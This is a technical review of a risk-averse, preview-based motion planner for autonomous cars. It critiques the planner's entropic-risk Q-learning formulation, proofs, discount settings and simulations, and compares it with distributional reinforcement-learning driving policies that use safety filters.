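The planner builds the inequalities from random samples. It takes several different policies, 10 in the simulation, and generates 1,000 records for each. A record contains a cell, the policy's action there, a next cell drawn from the transition probabilities, and the policy's action in that next cell. The preview gives the cost of each action, and an average over samples replaces the expectation inside the logarithm. The planner generates this data without driving the car, so the car never has to try a dangerous manoeuvre to determine its cost.

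The planner can do this only because it already has the transition probabilities and a forecast of the costs. Despite the name "Q-learning", this is closer to planning with a model than to learning from experience. Ordinary Q-learning is useful when the transition probabilities are unknown. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* proposes a Q-learning method for entropic risk because the existing model-based algorithms need full access to those probabilities.

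In the first simulated problem, sampling doesn't reduce the work, because there are 10,000 records and only 3,861 inequalities. A program could write out every inequality from the model instead. Sampling makes more sense for much larger grids, where listing every constraint would take too long. For those, Mazouchi and colleagues also suggest replacing the table of Q-values with a function that has fewer parameters.

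Sampling can also make the planner less cautious if each record contains its own random draw of the cost. The Q-value for a cell and an action then has to satisfy the inequality from every record of that pair, so the lowest draw sets the limit. The simulation has about eight records per pair. With a scale of 1, the lowest of eight draws averages about an eighth of the true mean, so the planner would underestimate the cost of risky cells. Using the mean cost, or better its entropic risk, in every record would avoid the problem.

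Most of the learning from data would happen outside the optimisation, for example in a traffic predictor trained on recordings of real traffic. An engineer who wants to know how well the planner performs in unfamiliar traffic should therefore look mainly at the predictor.

### Checking the plan and steering the car

The forecast may be wrong by the time the car has driven a few cells. A feasibility check unit therefore compares the plan with the latest information much more often than the grid updates. It computes which positions the car can reach while following the remaining waypoints and checks whether any of those positions are in cells that are now high-risk or unsafe. If the probability of a violation exceeds a threshold, the unit rejects the plan.

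Mazouchi and colleagues describe this process with a hybrid automaton, a model that combines continuous motion with sudden switches. Here the car moves continuously, and there are three kinds of switch. The environment switches every 0.2 s, when the cells receive new labels. The planner switches to a new plan when the old one runs out, after about eight seconds. It also replans as soon as the feasibility check fails, which happens after four seconds in the first simulated scenario.

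During a replanning switch, an emergency controller called the safety mode takes over for at least one interval while the planner solves the optimisation again. Suppose the van behind accelerates after the car has begun to pull out, and the feasibility check fails. The safety mode then takes control while the planner searches for a new route from the car's current position.

Mazouchi and colleagues name the safety mode but do not design it. This leaves both the emergency response and the planner incomplete, because the planner's risk labels depend on the safety mode. A cell is low-risk if the safety mode can avoid a crash from there, and high-risk if there is a significant chance that it cannot. Applying these definitions requires knowing how hard the safety mode brakes, how sharply it steers and how quickly it reacts. A better emergency controller would turn some high-risk cells into low-risk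 ones and so change the plan.

The feasibility check and the safety mode act as a safety filter, but the filter is not independent of the planner, because the planner and the check both use the risk assessment unit's list of dangerous cells. If the unit's predictor misses a van, the van is missing from both. The check protects against outdated forecasts if the newer forecasts are right.

The steering controller is the bottom layer. In the simulation it is a linear quadratic regulator, which uses a simplified model of the car with one front wheel and one rear wheel. It sets the steering angle δ to minimise this cost, added up over time:

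3 × (lateral error)² + (yaw angle)² + (sideslip angle)² + (yaw rate)² + δ²

The lateral error is the distance between the car and the planned path. Yaw is the direction the car points, and sideslip is the angle between that direction and the direction it moves. The regulator is designed to keep the car close to the path without swinging it about or steering too hard. It has no information about other vehicles, so only the layers above it can avoid them.

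The planner can work with other low-level controllers, as long as its transition probabilities describe how well they perform. Driving straight to the next waypoint is easier than turning sharply towards it, so a sharp turn should have a lower probability of success. The feasibility check relies on a stronger assumption, that the low-level controller can always get from one cell to the next within one interval. An engineer would have to test this on the real car, especially on wet roads and near the limits of tyre grip.

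### Where the ideas come from

Engineers worked on preview in steering long before this planner. *Optimal Preview Car Steering Control* combines a linear model of the car with a model of the road ahead, and minimises a quadratic cost of path error, heading error and steering angle. That cost closely resembles the one in the planner's steering layer. The older controller uses the previewed road directly to choose the steering angle, whereas in this planner the preview goes into the grid and the regulator only follows the resulting path.

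Work of that kind aimed at better tracking, whereas Liu and Ozay (2019), in *Safety Control with Preview Automaton*, studied what preview contributes to safety. Their simplest example is a system with two modes and three states, one of which is unsafe. To avoid the unsafe state, the system must be in the first state whenever the first mode is active and in the second state whenever the second mode is active. A controller cannot keep the system safe if it learns of a mode change only when it happens, but one step of warning gives it time to move the system to the required state.

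They also proved that when the length of the warning varies, only the shortest warning matters for guaranteed safety. For example, a sensor that usually detects a bend eight seconds ahead but sometimes only two seconds ahead gives no better guarantee than one that always detects it two seconds ahead. A risk-averse planner can still benefit from the longer warnings because it works with probabilities, not guarantees.

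Later studies measured the benefit of preview for lane keeping. *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (2021) simulated a car at 30 m/s, with a supervisor that corrected any steering that would have broken a safety condition. The car left its lane at the second time step when the supervisor had no preview of the road, but stayed in its lane throughout when the supervisor had five steps of preview. Liu and Ozay studied lane keeping at the same speed in 2023 and found that the controller gains most from the first seven steps of preview.

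The planner's optimisation adapts a long-known method from operations research, which solves a Markov decision process as a linear program with the unknown values as variables and one inequality for each choice. Mazouchi and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by de Farias and Van Roy that used this method to find approximate solutions. The planner keeps the structure but replaces the average in each inequality with entropic risk.

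For the reachability module, Mazouchi and colleagues cite the 2019 paper by Liu and Ozay and a 2010 work by Althoff on assessing the safety of autonomous cars. Reachability can support formal proofs that a vehicle will not enter a dangerous state, but this planner uses it mainly to set the labels, which are then used to set the costs. The optimisation can therefore route the car through a high-risk cell if the alternatives have higher costs.

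### Claimed advantages over other planners

Mazouchi and colleagues first compare their planner with rapidly-exploring random trees, which grow a tree of possible paths from the car's position by repeatedly picking a random point and extending the nearest branch towards it. They claim that their planner can optimise more realistic objectives than distance to the goal and can account for the variability of the cost. This comparison is fair for the basic method, which mainly looks for any path that avoids obstacles. It is less convincing for newer variants, including a risk-averse one in their own reference list. They say that earlier risk-averse planners for autonomous vehicles only work in stationary or known environments and do not use preview. They also claim that reusing earlier samples speeds up planning, but they did not test this.

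Mazouchi and colleagues also offer the planner as an alternative to model predictive control, which optimises a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one, then solves the problem again. Model predictive control can also use preview, and they cite several risk-averse versions of it. One difference is that their optimisation gives a value for every cell in the grid. If a gust of wind pushes the car into the neighbouring cell, the planner already has an action for it, whereas a basic predictive controller has to solve its problem again.

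The grid limits this planner to three actions per cell, whereas a predictive controller can choose from a continuous range of steering angles and speeds. Using six actions instead of three doubles the number of unknowns to 2,574 and quadruples the number of constraints to 15,444. Both methods also plan only as far as their preview extends. Liu and Ozay point out that this makes it hard for predictive control to guarantee safety indefinitely, and the same objection applies to an eight-second grid.

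The planner offers most when compared with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a policy by trial and error. Mazouchi and colleagues argue that existing deep reinforcement learning methods ignore risk, need a great deal of interaction with the environment, and do not consider how hard a manoeuvre is for the low-level controller. They also criticise policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy in small steps and can diverge if the steps are the wrong size. Their planner avoids tuning a step size because it solves a single optimisation problem, and they provide a bound on the number of samples it needs.

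The claim about interaction with the environment needs qualification, because developers train these networks mostly in simulation. They do this before the car leaves the factory, and the finished network then needs only a quick calculation to choose each action. The preview-based planner needs no training, but it has to solve its optimisation repeatedly while the car is moving, and finish each time before changes in traffic make the answer out of date.

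## Do the planner's proofs and simulations show that it is safe?

The proofs and simulations do not show that the planner is safe. The proofs concern whether it finds the lowest-cost plan in a model of the road, and some establish less than Mazouchi and colleagues claim. The simulations cover two traffic scenes, with ten runs of each, and Mazouchi and colleagues report no collision rate. Most of the mathematical faults have simple repairs. The settings are a bigger worry, because they let the planner make use of only about two seconds of the eight-second preview it receives.

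Many of the figures below are calculations from the published formulas and settings, not results that the planner's designers report.

### One solution, but to a different problem

The planner's recursion defines each Q-value in terms of later ones, so the designers first have to prove that it has exactly one solution. Mazouchi and colleagues argue that it does because the recursion is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different guesses brings them closer together by at least a fixed factor. Their proof has a gap, because it needs a product of two constants to stay below 1, but the theorem allows a product of exactly 1, and the assumption behind it would allow anything up to 1.5 at the highway settings.

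The conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason. Raising every later Q-value by 10 raises the recursion's result by exactly 10γ, and raising any later value never lowers the result. On a finite grid, these two facts make the recursion a contraction with factor γ. At the highway setting of γ = 0.3, each application shrinks the largest gap between two estimates of the Q-values by at least 70%.

However, the solution does not minimise the stated objective, because that objective uses the static form of entropic risk and the planner solves the recursive form. At the highway settings, the static form would need a risk factor that shrinks with every move, from 0.06 to 0.018 to 0.0054 and to about 0.0005 by the fifth, but the planner uses 0.06 for every move. The recursive form is probably better for driving, but the proof that it is solved optimally does not apply to the static form.

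A second mismatch makes the planner less cautious. The recursion uses one logarithm for the cost of a move and another for the cost of everything after it, while the exact formula uses a single logarithm for their sum. The two agree if the immediate cost and the next cell are independent, but here the cost of a move depends on which cell the car enters.

Suppose a move has a 10% chance of taking the car into a cell that costs 10 to enter and leads to a further cost of 10, and otherwise costs nothing. With γ = 1 and α = 0.2, the single logarithm gives 9.25 and the two separate ones give 4.94. On the road, such costs tend to occur together, since a cell beside a swerving van is both dangerous to enter and likely to lead to something worse. Putting both costs inside one logarithm corrects the underestimate.

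### One next action for every outcome

Mazouchi and colleagues replace the minimum over next actions with a separate inequality for each one, and claim that the solution still equals the true Q-function. This is true if each action has only one possible outcome, but it can be false if an action has two or more.

A real car moves, finds out which cell it has reached, and then picks its next action. The planner's inequalities misrepresent this order because they use the same next action for every cell the car might reach, as if the car had to choose before finding out.

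In an invented example, again with γ = 1 and α = 0.2, a car tries to pull out from behind a lorry. With probability 0.9 it reaches the left lane, where going straight on has a cost of 0 and turning left again has a cost of 10. With probability 0.1 it stays behind the lorry, where going straight on has a cost of 10 and turning left has a cost of 0. Turning right has a cost of 10 in both places. A car that can look before it acts can choose a zero-cost action in either place, so the true Q-value of pulling out is 0.

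| Next action, fixed in advance | Cost if the move succeeds | Cost if it falls short | Limit on the Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 10 | 2.47 |
| Left | 10 | 0 | 9.55 |
| Right | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The optimisation raises the Q-value to the lowest limit, 2.47. If the alternative to pulling out is certain to have a cost of 2, the planner chooses it, even though pulling out has a cost of zero. With a plain average in place of entropic risk, the lowest limit would be 1 and the planner would correctly pull out, so in this case risk aversion enlarges the error enough to change the decision.

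Martinelli, Gargiani and Lygeros (2020), in *Data-driven optimal control with a relaxed linear program*, analysed this shortcut for planners that minimise the plain average. They swap the minimum and the average in the recursion and call the result a relaxed Bellman operator. They prove that its solution is never below the true Q-function and equals it for deterministic systems. Their argument for the upper bound also applies to entropic risk, because it requires only that raising a cost never lowers the score.

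Even an overestimate of cost can lead the planner to choose a worse action with a more predictable result. The planner compares actions with each other, and the overestimate is largest for actions whose outcome is uncertain and whose best follow-up depends on that outcome, such as manoeuvres that keep the car's options open.

Martinelli and colleagues prove that the shortcut does no harm in linear systems with quadratic costs. The relaxed solution there exceeds the true one by the same constant everywhere, so the best action does not change. *Data-Driven Optimal Control of Affine Systems* (Martinelli, Gargiani and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to systems with a constant drift and more general quadratic costs. A grid of lanes with collision penalties belongs to neither class.

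There is less evidence for non-linear systems. The 2020 paper tested the shortcut on an inverted pendulum on a cart. The relaxed program produced a controller with an average cost of about 29,100, compared with 29,200 for the version without the shortcut and 39,800 for a standard linear controller. The result is encouraging, but Martinelli and colleagues warn that the comparison depends on the details of the problem. *Bounded Linear Programs for Data-Driven Optimal Control via Moment-Matching* (Martinelli, Pezzetti and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, still describes the step from deterministic to random systems as "not trivial".

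An exact version for random systems already exists. It adds an unknown to each cell for the cost of the best action there, and the inequalities use that unknown instead of a fixed next action. On the highway grid, this would add 429 unknowns to the existing 1,287 but cut the inequalities from 3,861 to 2,574. The planner's inexact version therefore saves very little computation, if any.

### Is the optimisation convex?

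Mazouchi and colleagues describe their optimisation as convex and count this as an advantage over model predictive control. In a convex problem, the average of any two solutions that satisfy the constraints also satisfies them. The planner's problem, as written, does not have this property. Suppose a move leads with equal probability to two cells. If their later costs are 0 and 10, in either order, the inequality limits the move's Q-value to 7.17. If both costs are 5, the average of those two cases, the limit is 5. A Q-value of 7 therefore satisfies the inequality in the first two cases but not in their average.

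A change of variable fixes this. Let Y = exp(αQ). The inequality becomes

Y(s, a) ≤ exp(αg(s, a)) × E[Y(s′, a′)^γ]

For γ between 0 and 1, the function y^γ is concave (it bends downwards), and so is an average of such functions. A concave upper limit defines a convex set. The objective, a weighted sum of the logarithms of Y, is also concave, so the maximisation is a convex program. The change of variable is smooth and reversible, so the original version has no local maximum below the global one where a solver could stop. This is the main practical consequence of convexity, and it holds even though the claim of convexity is wrong as stated.

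The convex version would be hard to use at the published settings, though, because standard solvers are not built for Y-values so far apart. An action certain to cause a collision on the next move would have a Y-value of about 10²⁶⁰, compared with 1 for a safe action.

Martinelli and colleagues also point out that a program built from sampled inequalities often has no finite solution, and suggest that this may have held back the whole approach. In the planner's case, a Q-value can increase without limit if no sampled inequality bounds it from above. If the 10,000 random records in one version of the algorithm were drawn uniformly from the 1,287 pairs of cells and actions, there would be about a 42% chance that at least one pair had no record. Another version avoids this problem by going through every cell and action in turn.

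The highway problem can be solved exactly without relaxed inequalities, sampling or a solver. The car moves forward one row at every step and never returns, so a program can start at the last row and work backwards, calculating each of the 1,287 Q-values once. Applying the recursion repeatedly takes 39 rounds on this grid, although Mazouchi and colleagues prefer their single optimisation because repetition takes infinitely many rounds in theory.

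### Two seconds of foresight

Even with all these repairs, the planner's behaviour would depend on its settings. For the highway, these are α = 0.2 and a discount factor of γ = 0.3, with moves 0.2 s apart. That discount factor would be low for any task, and applying it five times a second leaves almost no weight on anything beyond the next couple of seconds.

The table shows how much entering an unsafe cell adds to the planner's score, assuming a penalty of 10,000. Because the recursion discounts even the first move, a collision that is certain to happen on that move adds 3,000 rather than 10,000. In the last column, the car has a one-in-a-million chance of entering the unsafe cell, and whether it does is undetermined until that move.

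| Move | Time ahead | Certain collision | One-in-a-million collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 s | 3,000 | 2,931 |
| 5 | 1 s | 24 | 24 |
| 10 | 2 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 4 s | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 |
| 39 | 7.8 s | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

In the table, a collision two seconds ahead counts for less than entering one low-risk cell on the next move, which adds about 0.3, even though a car travelling at 60 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² needs about 2.1 s to stop. By the end of the grid, the collision penalty is so small that adding it to 1 at ordinary computer precision would still give 1. The reward for reaching the goal shrinks in the same way, so at the start of the grid the goal has almost no influence on what the planner does.

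The planner scores a one-in-a-million chance of collision on the next move almost as high as a certain collision. A plain average would score that chance at 0.003, while the planner scores it at 2,931. This is close to worst-case planning, in which any possible collision counts as a certain one. It happens because the planner takes the exponential of the risk factor times the discounted cost, which is 600 here, and exp(600) is so large that multiplying it by any realistic probability barely lowers the score.

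Together, these two effects can make the planner choose the more dangerous of two actions. Suppose one action has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision on the next move, and another has a 99% chance of a collision on the move after that. The first scores about 2,931 and the second about 900, so the planner chooses the second.

Sampling also makes these scores unstable. With 1,500 sampled outcomes for a move, the one-in-a-million collision will almost certainly not appear, and the score will be 0. If it appears once, the score will be 2,963.

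Mazouchi and colleagues acknowledge that the discount factor limits the effective planning horizon, but they do not work out how short it is at their settings. The risk assessment unit can partly compensate if it is accurate. It labels a cell unsafe if a crash will follow whatever the car does, so a cell that leads inevitably to a collision four seconds later should carry the full penalty from the start. But this foresight depends on the labels, which the proofs for the optimisation do not cover. Cells from which a crash is likely but not inevitable count only as high-risk, and their average cost is only about 1 at the published settings.

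The planner's score, with these settings, also can't be converted into an upper limit on the probability of a crash. The Chernoff bound gives such a limit for entropic risk when the penalty for a crash is much larger than the score. But the penalty for a crash two seconds ahead is 0.06, while a plan that enters a single low-risk cell scores about 0.3, so the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

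The simplest fix is to stop discounting, since every plan on this grid ends after 39 moves. Setting γ = 1 would also make the static and recursive objectives agree, provided both costs are inside one logarithm. The designers would then have to lower α, because at α = 0.2 a one-in-a-million chance of collision anywhere on the grid would count as a cost of 9,931, nearly the 10,000 assigned to a certain collision. At α = 0.0001 it would count as 0.017, compared with its average cost of 0.01.

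### The highway simulation

The first simulated scene lasts 12 seconds on a straight three-lane road 203 m long. Each lane is 6 m wide, roughly 60% wider than an ordinary motorway lane. The controlled car travels at about 60 km/h. Mazouchi and colleagues list starting positions for four other vehicles and speeds for three of them. Those three move at about 9 km/h, one in the same direction as the car and two towards it. The scene is unusual for a highway, and driving through it is closer to weaving around slow obstacles than to merging or overtaking in normal traffic.

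Every vehicle in the simulation keeps a constant speed, and none brakes suddenly, cuts in or reacts to the car. The simulation also supplies the occupancy probability of each cell, so the traffic predictor can't be wrong. These simplifications are reasonable in a first demonstration of an algorithm, but they remove most of the events that cause collisions.

The feasibility check rejects the first plan after four seconds, and the new plan takes the car to the end of the road, so the check can trigger replanning in at least one case. Mazouchi and colleagues report the car's path as an average over ten runs, with a band from the 10th to the 90th percentile. With ten runs, the band leaves out roughly the most extreme run on each side, and those are the runs to examine first when judging safety.

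They also ran a risk-neutral version of the planner, with α = 0, and show its first four seconds. They found that the car's planned position varies significantly less with risk aversion, but they give no figure for the difference. Variation in position is also a weak stand-in for safety, because a car that followed the same path into a collision in every run would show no variation.

The paper does not report how many simulation runs ended in a collision, with or without risk aversion. Even if none of the ten did, a true collision rate of up to 26% per run would be compatible with that result at 95% confidence. The ten runs total two minutes of driving over about 2 km.

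The planner also assumes that the car can move sideways faster than friction allows. Its "left" action moves the car to the next column of cells, 2 m to the side, in 0.2 s. From straight-ahead driving, that takes a sideways acceleration of about 100 m/s². The listed friction coefficient of 0.8 allows about 7.8 m/s², enough to shift the car by 16 cm in that time. Moving 2 m takes at least 0.7 s, or four moves. The low-level controller can smooth the waypoints into a drivable path, but the car will then pass through different cells from the ones whose risks the planner added up.

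The simulation would not expose this problem, because its linear model of the car puts no limit on tyre grip. The car starts with a yaw rate of 0.7 rad/s, which in a steady turn at its forward speed would mean a sideways acceleration of 11.7 m/s², about one and a half times what the tyres could provide.

### Overtaking a bicycle

The second scene comes from Althoff, Stursberg and Buss (2009). A car has to overtake a bicycle before reaching a T-junction, while another car approaches. The planner receives three seconds of preview, with moves 0.45 s apart. The overtaking car starts at 18 km/h and can change speed, and the model limits its total acceleration to 5 m/s², so the physics is more believable than in the highway scene.

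The traffic forecast is also better. Mazouchi and colleagues compute the occupancy probabilities instead of assuming that they are available. They use the 2009 method, which does most of its calculations in advance. The discount factor is even lower, at 0.22, but the moves are further apart. After six moves, or 2.7 s, a cost keeps about 1/8,800 of its weight.

The published results cover four stages of the manoeuvre, again averaged over ten runs, and the computing time. They don't include a collision rate either, or a comparison with a risk-neutral planner. Computing took 1.719 s in total, including 0.581 s for the risk assessment unit and 0.306 s for the feasibility check. The 2009 method took 1.481 s in a similar setup, so the new planner took about 16% longer.

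It is unclear what the 1.719 s computing time covers, and so whether it is fast enough. If it is the total for the ten-second simulation, the planner runs comfortably faster than real time. If it is the time for one plan, the traffic information changes almost four times and the car travels 8.6 m at its starting speed before the plan is ready. Mazouchi and colleagues used parallel computing in MATLAB for this scene and reported no computing time for the highway scene.

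The paper concedes that the older method is less demanding but argues that it doesn't produce an optimal path. It doesn't measure how much better the new planner's path is. It also predicts large savings from reusing knowledge from earlier situations, but did not test this.

The older method is also the only other planner in either simulation. Mazouchi and colleagues claim to improve on random trees, model predictive control and deep reinforcement learning, but they did not run any of them.

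### What the planner takes for granted

A proof or a simulation supports a safety case only if its assumptions hold on the road. The planner rests on at least eight.

| Assumption | What the designers offer | What a safety case would need |
|---|---|---|
| Perception does not drift | A stated assumption | Detection rates by distance, weather and sensor condition, and a way to notice when they fall |
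| The traffic forecast is right | Given in one simulation, computed in the other | A comparison of forecast and observed behaviour, especially for rare manoeuvres |
| The transition probabilities are known and do not change | A suggestion to use the controller's success rate | Measurements at different speeds and loads, on dry and wet roads |
| The low-level controller always reaches the next cell in one interval | A stated assumption and a linear model of the car | A grid that matches what the car can do, and track tests near the limits of grip |
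| Traffic flows smoothly enough for a long plan | A remark that drivers rarely brake or change lanes suddenly | Data on how often they do, and tests of what happens next |
| The feasibility check notices trouble in time | One successful detection on the highway | Rates of missed and late detections |
| The safety mode avoids a crash while the planner replans | A place for it in the design | An actual emergency controller, tested from every kind of low-risk cell |
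| The new plan arrives in time | An average or total time on a desktop processor | The longest computing time on the car's own hardware |

Mazouchi and colleagues assume smooth traffic to justify planning many moves ahead, which saves computation. This assumption is true most of the time, but it fails when a driver brakes or changes lanes without warning, and those are the situations a risk-averse planner is meant to handle.

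Several of the assumptions also tend to fail together. If a van in the next lane swerves to avoid debris, the forecast is wrong, the traffic is no longer smooth, and the feasibility check has to detect the change within a fraction of a second. The safety mode then has to take over, probably in a cell whose label came from the same faulty forecast. A safety case could not multiply the failure rates of these parts as if they were independent. It would need tests of the whole chain in which testers deliberately introduce errors into the forecast.

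The designers' strongest reply is that the planner does not have to get everything right at the start, because it keeps checking and replanning. Replanning can provide the best path for the latest forecast, up to the errors described above. This is weaker than the designers' claim that replanning will "guarantee" that the path remains the best risk-averse one during actual driving.

### Follow-up work

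Mazouchi and colleagues end by saying they plan to study the approach in more depth with advanced simulators such as CARLA, including the transfer of knowledge between situations. More than three years after the journal version, no CARLA results, public code or vehicle trials of this planner seem to have appeared. A CARLA study would be a step forward if it included other drivers who react, a predictor that makes mistakes, and enough runs to count collisions.

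Related mathematics has since advanced. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* proves that its Q-learning algorithm for entropic risk, which does not discount rewards, converges to the best fixed policy. Martinelli and colleagues show how to choose the weights in a sampled linear program so that it has a finite solution. Their method applies to deterministic systems and costs that are not adjusted for risk, so it would have to be extended to support a risk-averse planner in random traffic.

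## How do other learned driving policies account for risk?

Most other learned driving policies estimate the spread of possible outcomes from experience, whereas Mazouchi and colleagues' planner relies on a traffic forecast. A neural network learns from simulated driving how well or badly each action can turn out, and the policy applies a risk measure to that estimate. The measure is usually CVaR, the average over the worst fraction of cases.

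### Learning a distribution instead of an average

In reinforcement learning, a critic is a network that estimates the Q-function. An ordinary critic outputs one number for each action, the expected return (the return is the total discounted reward). A distributional critic instead outputs a set of quantiles of the return. For example, the car's return falls below the 10% quantile in 10% of cases. These methods maximise rewards, so low returns are the bad outcomes.

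The critic learns a quantile by making unequal corrections. For the 10% quantile, it raises its estimate by 0.1 of the step size when a return is higher than the estimate and lowers it by 0.9 of the step size when a return is lower. These corrections balance when 10% of returns are below the estimate. To learn before a trip ends, the critic adds the reward for one time step to its own discounted quantiles for the next state and treats the results as sample returns. This method, called bootstrapping, saves a lot of data, but errors in the estimates for later states spread to those for earlier states.

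Suppose that a car is waiting to cross a junction, and a critic with eight quantiles gives these invented returns:

| Action | Quantiles of the return | Mean | CVaR, worst 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | −40, 6, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 3.25 | −17 |
| Wait | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

A policy that maximises the mean goes, while a policy that maximises CVaR waits. The CVaR here depends only on the two lowest quantiles.

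The number of quantiles limits how rare a danger the critic can represent. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 fixed quantiles. If these are evenly spaced, the lowest is at about 1.6%. In the earlier overtaking example, the probability of a crash was 0.1%, so a well-trained critic would put all 32 quantiles at or very near the smooth outcome, and its CVaR would hardly reflect the crash. Implicit quantile networks avoid the fixed grid by taking the quantile level as an input. The policy can then evaluate the worst 0.1% of outcomes, but the estimate is only meaningful if the training data contain enough crashes.

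### Telling bad luck from ignorance

A wide spread of returns can mean that the traffic is unpredictable, or that the critic has seen too little of it. Training several critics on the same task, as an ensemble, helps to separate this aleatoric uncertainty from the epistemic kind. The method relies on a standard identity:

Var(Z) = E_M[Var(Z | M)] + Var_M(E[Z | M])

Z is the return and M is the model, in practice one of the critics. The first term, the average spread within each critic's distribution, measures aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the disagreement between the critics' averages, measures epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues apply the same split to the worst 25% of outcomes. They measure epistemic uncertainty by the standard deviation of the critics' CVaRs, and aleatoric uncertainty by the typical spread inside each critic's tail.

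In the junction example, the tail for "go" consists of −40 and 6, which have a standard deviation of 23. If five critics estimate the CVaR as −17, −16, −18, −17 and −17, the epistemic part is only 0.6. In an unfamiliar scene, their estimates might be −17, 2, −30, 5 and −10, and the epistemic part would be 12.8.

Li and colleagues need the critics to disagree where data are scarce, so they train each one on a different random subset of the data and add a frozen network with random weights to it. The trainable part of each critic learns to cancel out the frozen part where there is plenty of data, but the random differences remain elsewhere.

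Li and colleagues' design has two weaknesses. All five critics learn from a shared target, the average of the ensemble's predictions for the next state, so an error in that target can make them all wrong in the same way. Their agreement would then be mistaken for low epistemic uncertainty. The design also merges the two parts into one total before using them. In the example, moving to the unfamiliar scene raises the epistemic part about twentyfold but the total only from 23.0 to 26.3.

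In 2019, Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll trained a distributional critic for crossing simulated intersections, then chose actions by applying risk measures such as CVaR to its output. Kamran and colleagues studied intersections with a blocked view. In 2020 they penalised risky situations as well as collisions during training, and in 2021 they used distributional estimates to adjust how conservatively a policy drives. Hoel, Wolff and Laine combined quantiles with an ensemble in 2021 so that a driving policy could estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

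### A risk-averse policy with a safety filter

Li and colleagues' RUDC framework, meant for junctions without traffic lights, adds a safety filter to the quantiles and the ensemble. A policy network proposes an acceleration and a steering angle ten times a second, and training favours actions with a high CVaR over the worst 25% of outcomes, averaged over five critics. The discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a penalty eight seconds ahead keeps about 45% of its weight, whereas the Mazouchi planner's settings give almost no weight to a penalty only two seconds ahead.

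The filter uses a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive when the car is safe and negative when it is not. In RUDC, h is the squared distance to another vehicle minus the square of the required distance. The filter only allows actions that satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − λ) × h(now)

where λ is between 0 and 1. If h starts out positive, it can shrink but never become negative.

Suppose that λ is 0.1, one of the published settings, and the required distance is 5 m. At 20 m from a van, h is 375 and can fall to 337.5 in one step of a tenth of a second, so the car can move 0.96 m closer. At 7 m, it can move only 0.17 m closer in the same time. The car can therefore approach quickly from far away but has to slow down as it gets near.

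Braking changes speed first and distance later, so a limit on distance alone can take effect too late. High-order barrier functions solve this by also accounting for how fast h changes. The two versions of RUDC, RUDC-E and RUDC-T, use different formulas for this. The filter then finds the action that satisfies the condition for every nearby vehicle and road edge and is closest to what the policy proposed.

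The mathematical guarantee holds only if other vehicles move at constant velocity, as the filter predicts, and if a permitted action always exists within the limits of the brakes and steering. Li and colleagues leave the second condition to future work.

RUDC then changes the condition to

h(predicted next) + w + δ ≥ (1 − λ) × h(now)

Here w is a learned correction for prediction errors, and δ depends on the critics' total uncertainty. When that uncertainty is below its 95th percentile, δ is positive, which loosens the condition. The filter is therefore looser than a standard one for about 95% of decisions and tighter for the most uncertain 5%.

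The formula does not support Li and colleagues' claim that this maintains the safety guarantees. When h is zero, a standard filter does not let it fall further, while RUDC's lets it fall to −δ in a single step. With λ at 0.1, a series of loosened steps could take h close to −10δ, even if the correction w were always exact. The proof that h stays positive therefore no longer applies, although a negative h does not necessarily mean a collision, because the required distance includes a safety buffer.

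### What the junction tests found

The results show a reason to loosen the filter. Li and colleagues tested RUDC in Highway-Env, a simplified traffic simulator where other cars follow a formula and yield according to priority. The first task was to cross a junction to a random destination, with 20 vehicles per kilometre. The second was to turn left across traffic, with 30 vehicles per kilometre. All figures in the table are percentages of attempts.

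| Method | Random: success | Random: froze | Random: violation | Dense left: success | Dense left: froze | Dense left: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 75.4 | 3.5 | 21.1 | 61.3 | 3.3 | 35.3 |
| Distributional soft actor-critic | 80.8 | 4.6 | 14.6 | 71.3 | 7.1 | 21.6 |
| Recovery RL | 43.0 | 42.0 | 15.0 | 36.9 | 47.3 | 15.8 |
| Unrolling Safety Layer | 88.5 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 81.6 | 1.9 | 16.5 |
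| RUDC without filter | 89.4 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 83.3 | 1.2 | 15.5 |
| RUDC-T with standard filter | 9.2 | 86.2 | 4.6 | 8.5 | 88.1 | 3.4 |
| RUDC-T | 92.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 86.3 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| RUDC-E | 91.7 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 87.1 | 4.1 | 8.8 |

Soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement-learning method, has no risk objective. Recovery RL hands control to a backup policy when the estimated risk passes a threshold. The Unrolling Safety Layer repeatedly adjusts a risky action until its estimated cost is acceptable. Three other safe-learning methods had violation rates of 12.4% to 22.5% in the first task and 22.3% to 36.1% in the second.

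RUDC did best overall, and the filter seems to have contributed more than the risk-averse objective. Adding CVaR and the ensemble to the distributional soft actor-critic cut violations from 14.6% to 10.1% in the first task. Adding the uncertainty-aware filter to complete RUDC then cut them to 4.5%. The pattern was the same in dense traffic. When Li and colleagues varied the CVaR level, averaging over all outcomes led to more violations, while considering only the very worst outcomes made the car freeze in normal traffic.

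With the standard filter, the car froze in more than 80% of attempts. It still had violations, even though the filter is supposed to keep it safe. The published violation rate combines collisions with traffic-rule infractions, so some of the violations may have been infractions that the barrier function doesn't cover. Any collisions would mean that one of the filter's assumptions failed, even in a simple simulator.

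RUDC-T committed a violation in about one of every 22 crossings in the first task and one of every 13 in dense traffic. These rates are too high for public roads, but the comparison with other methods is still useful. RUDC-T drove more slowly than the soft actor-critic, averaging 7.3 m/s against 8.5 m/s, and kept a larger minimum gap, averaging 6.3 m against 2.1 m.

The dense left turn is partly a test outside the training distribution, because traffic was 50% denser than in the standard task. Li and colleagues also tried a junction blocked by three crashed cars. As the car approached, the critics' uncertainty rose sharply and the filter intervened more strongly. The car braked, drove slowly around the wreckage and reached its destination. The system behaved as intended, but they present only a single illustrated run, which can't show how often the uncertainty estimate would rise in time.

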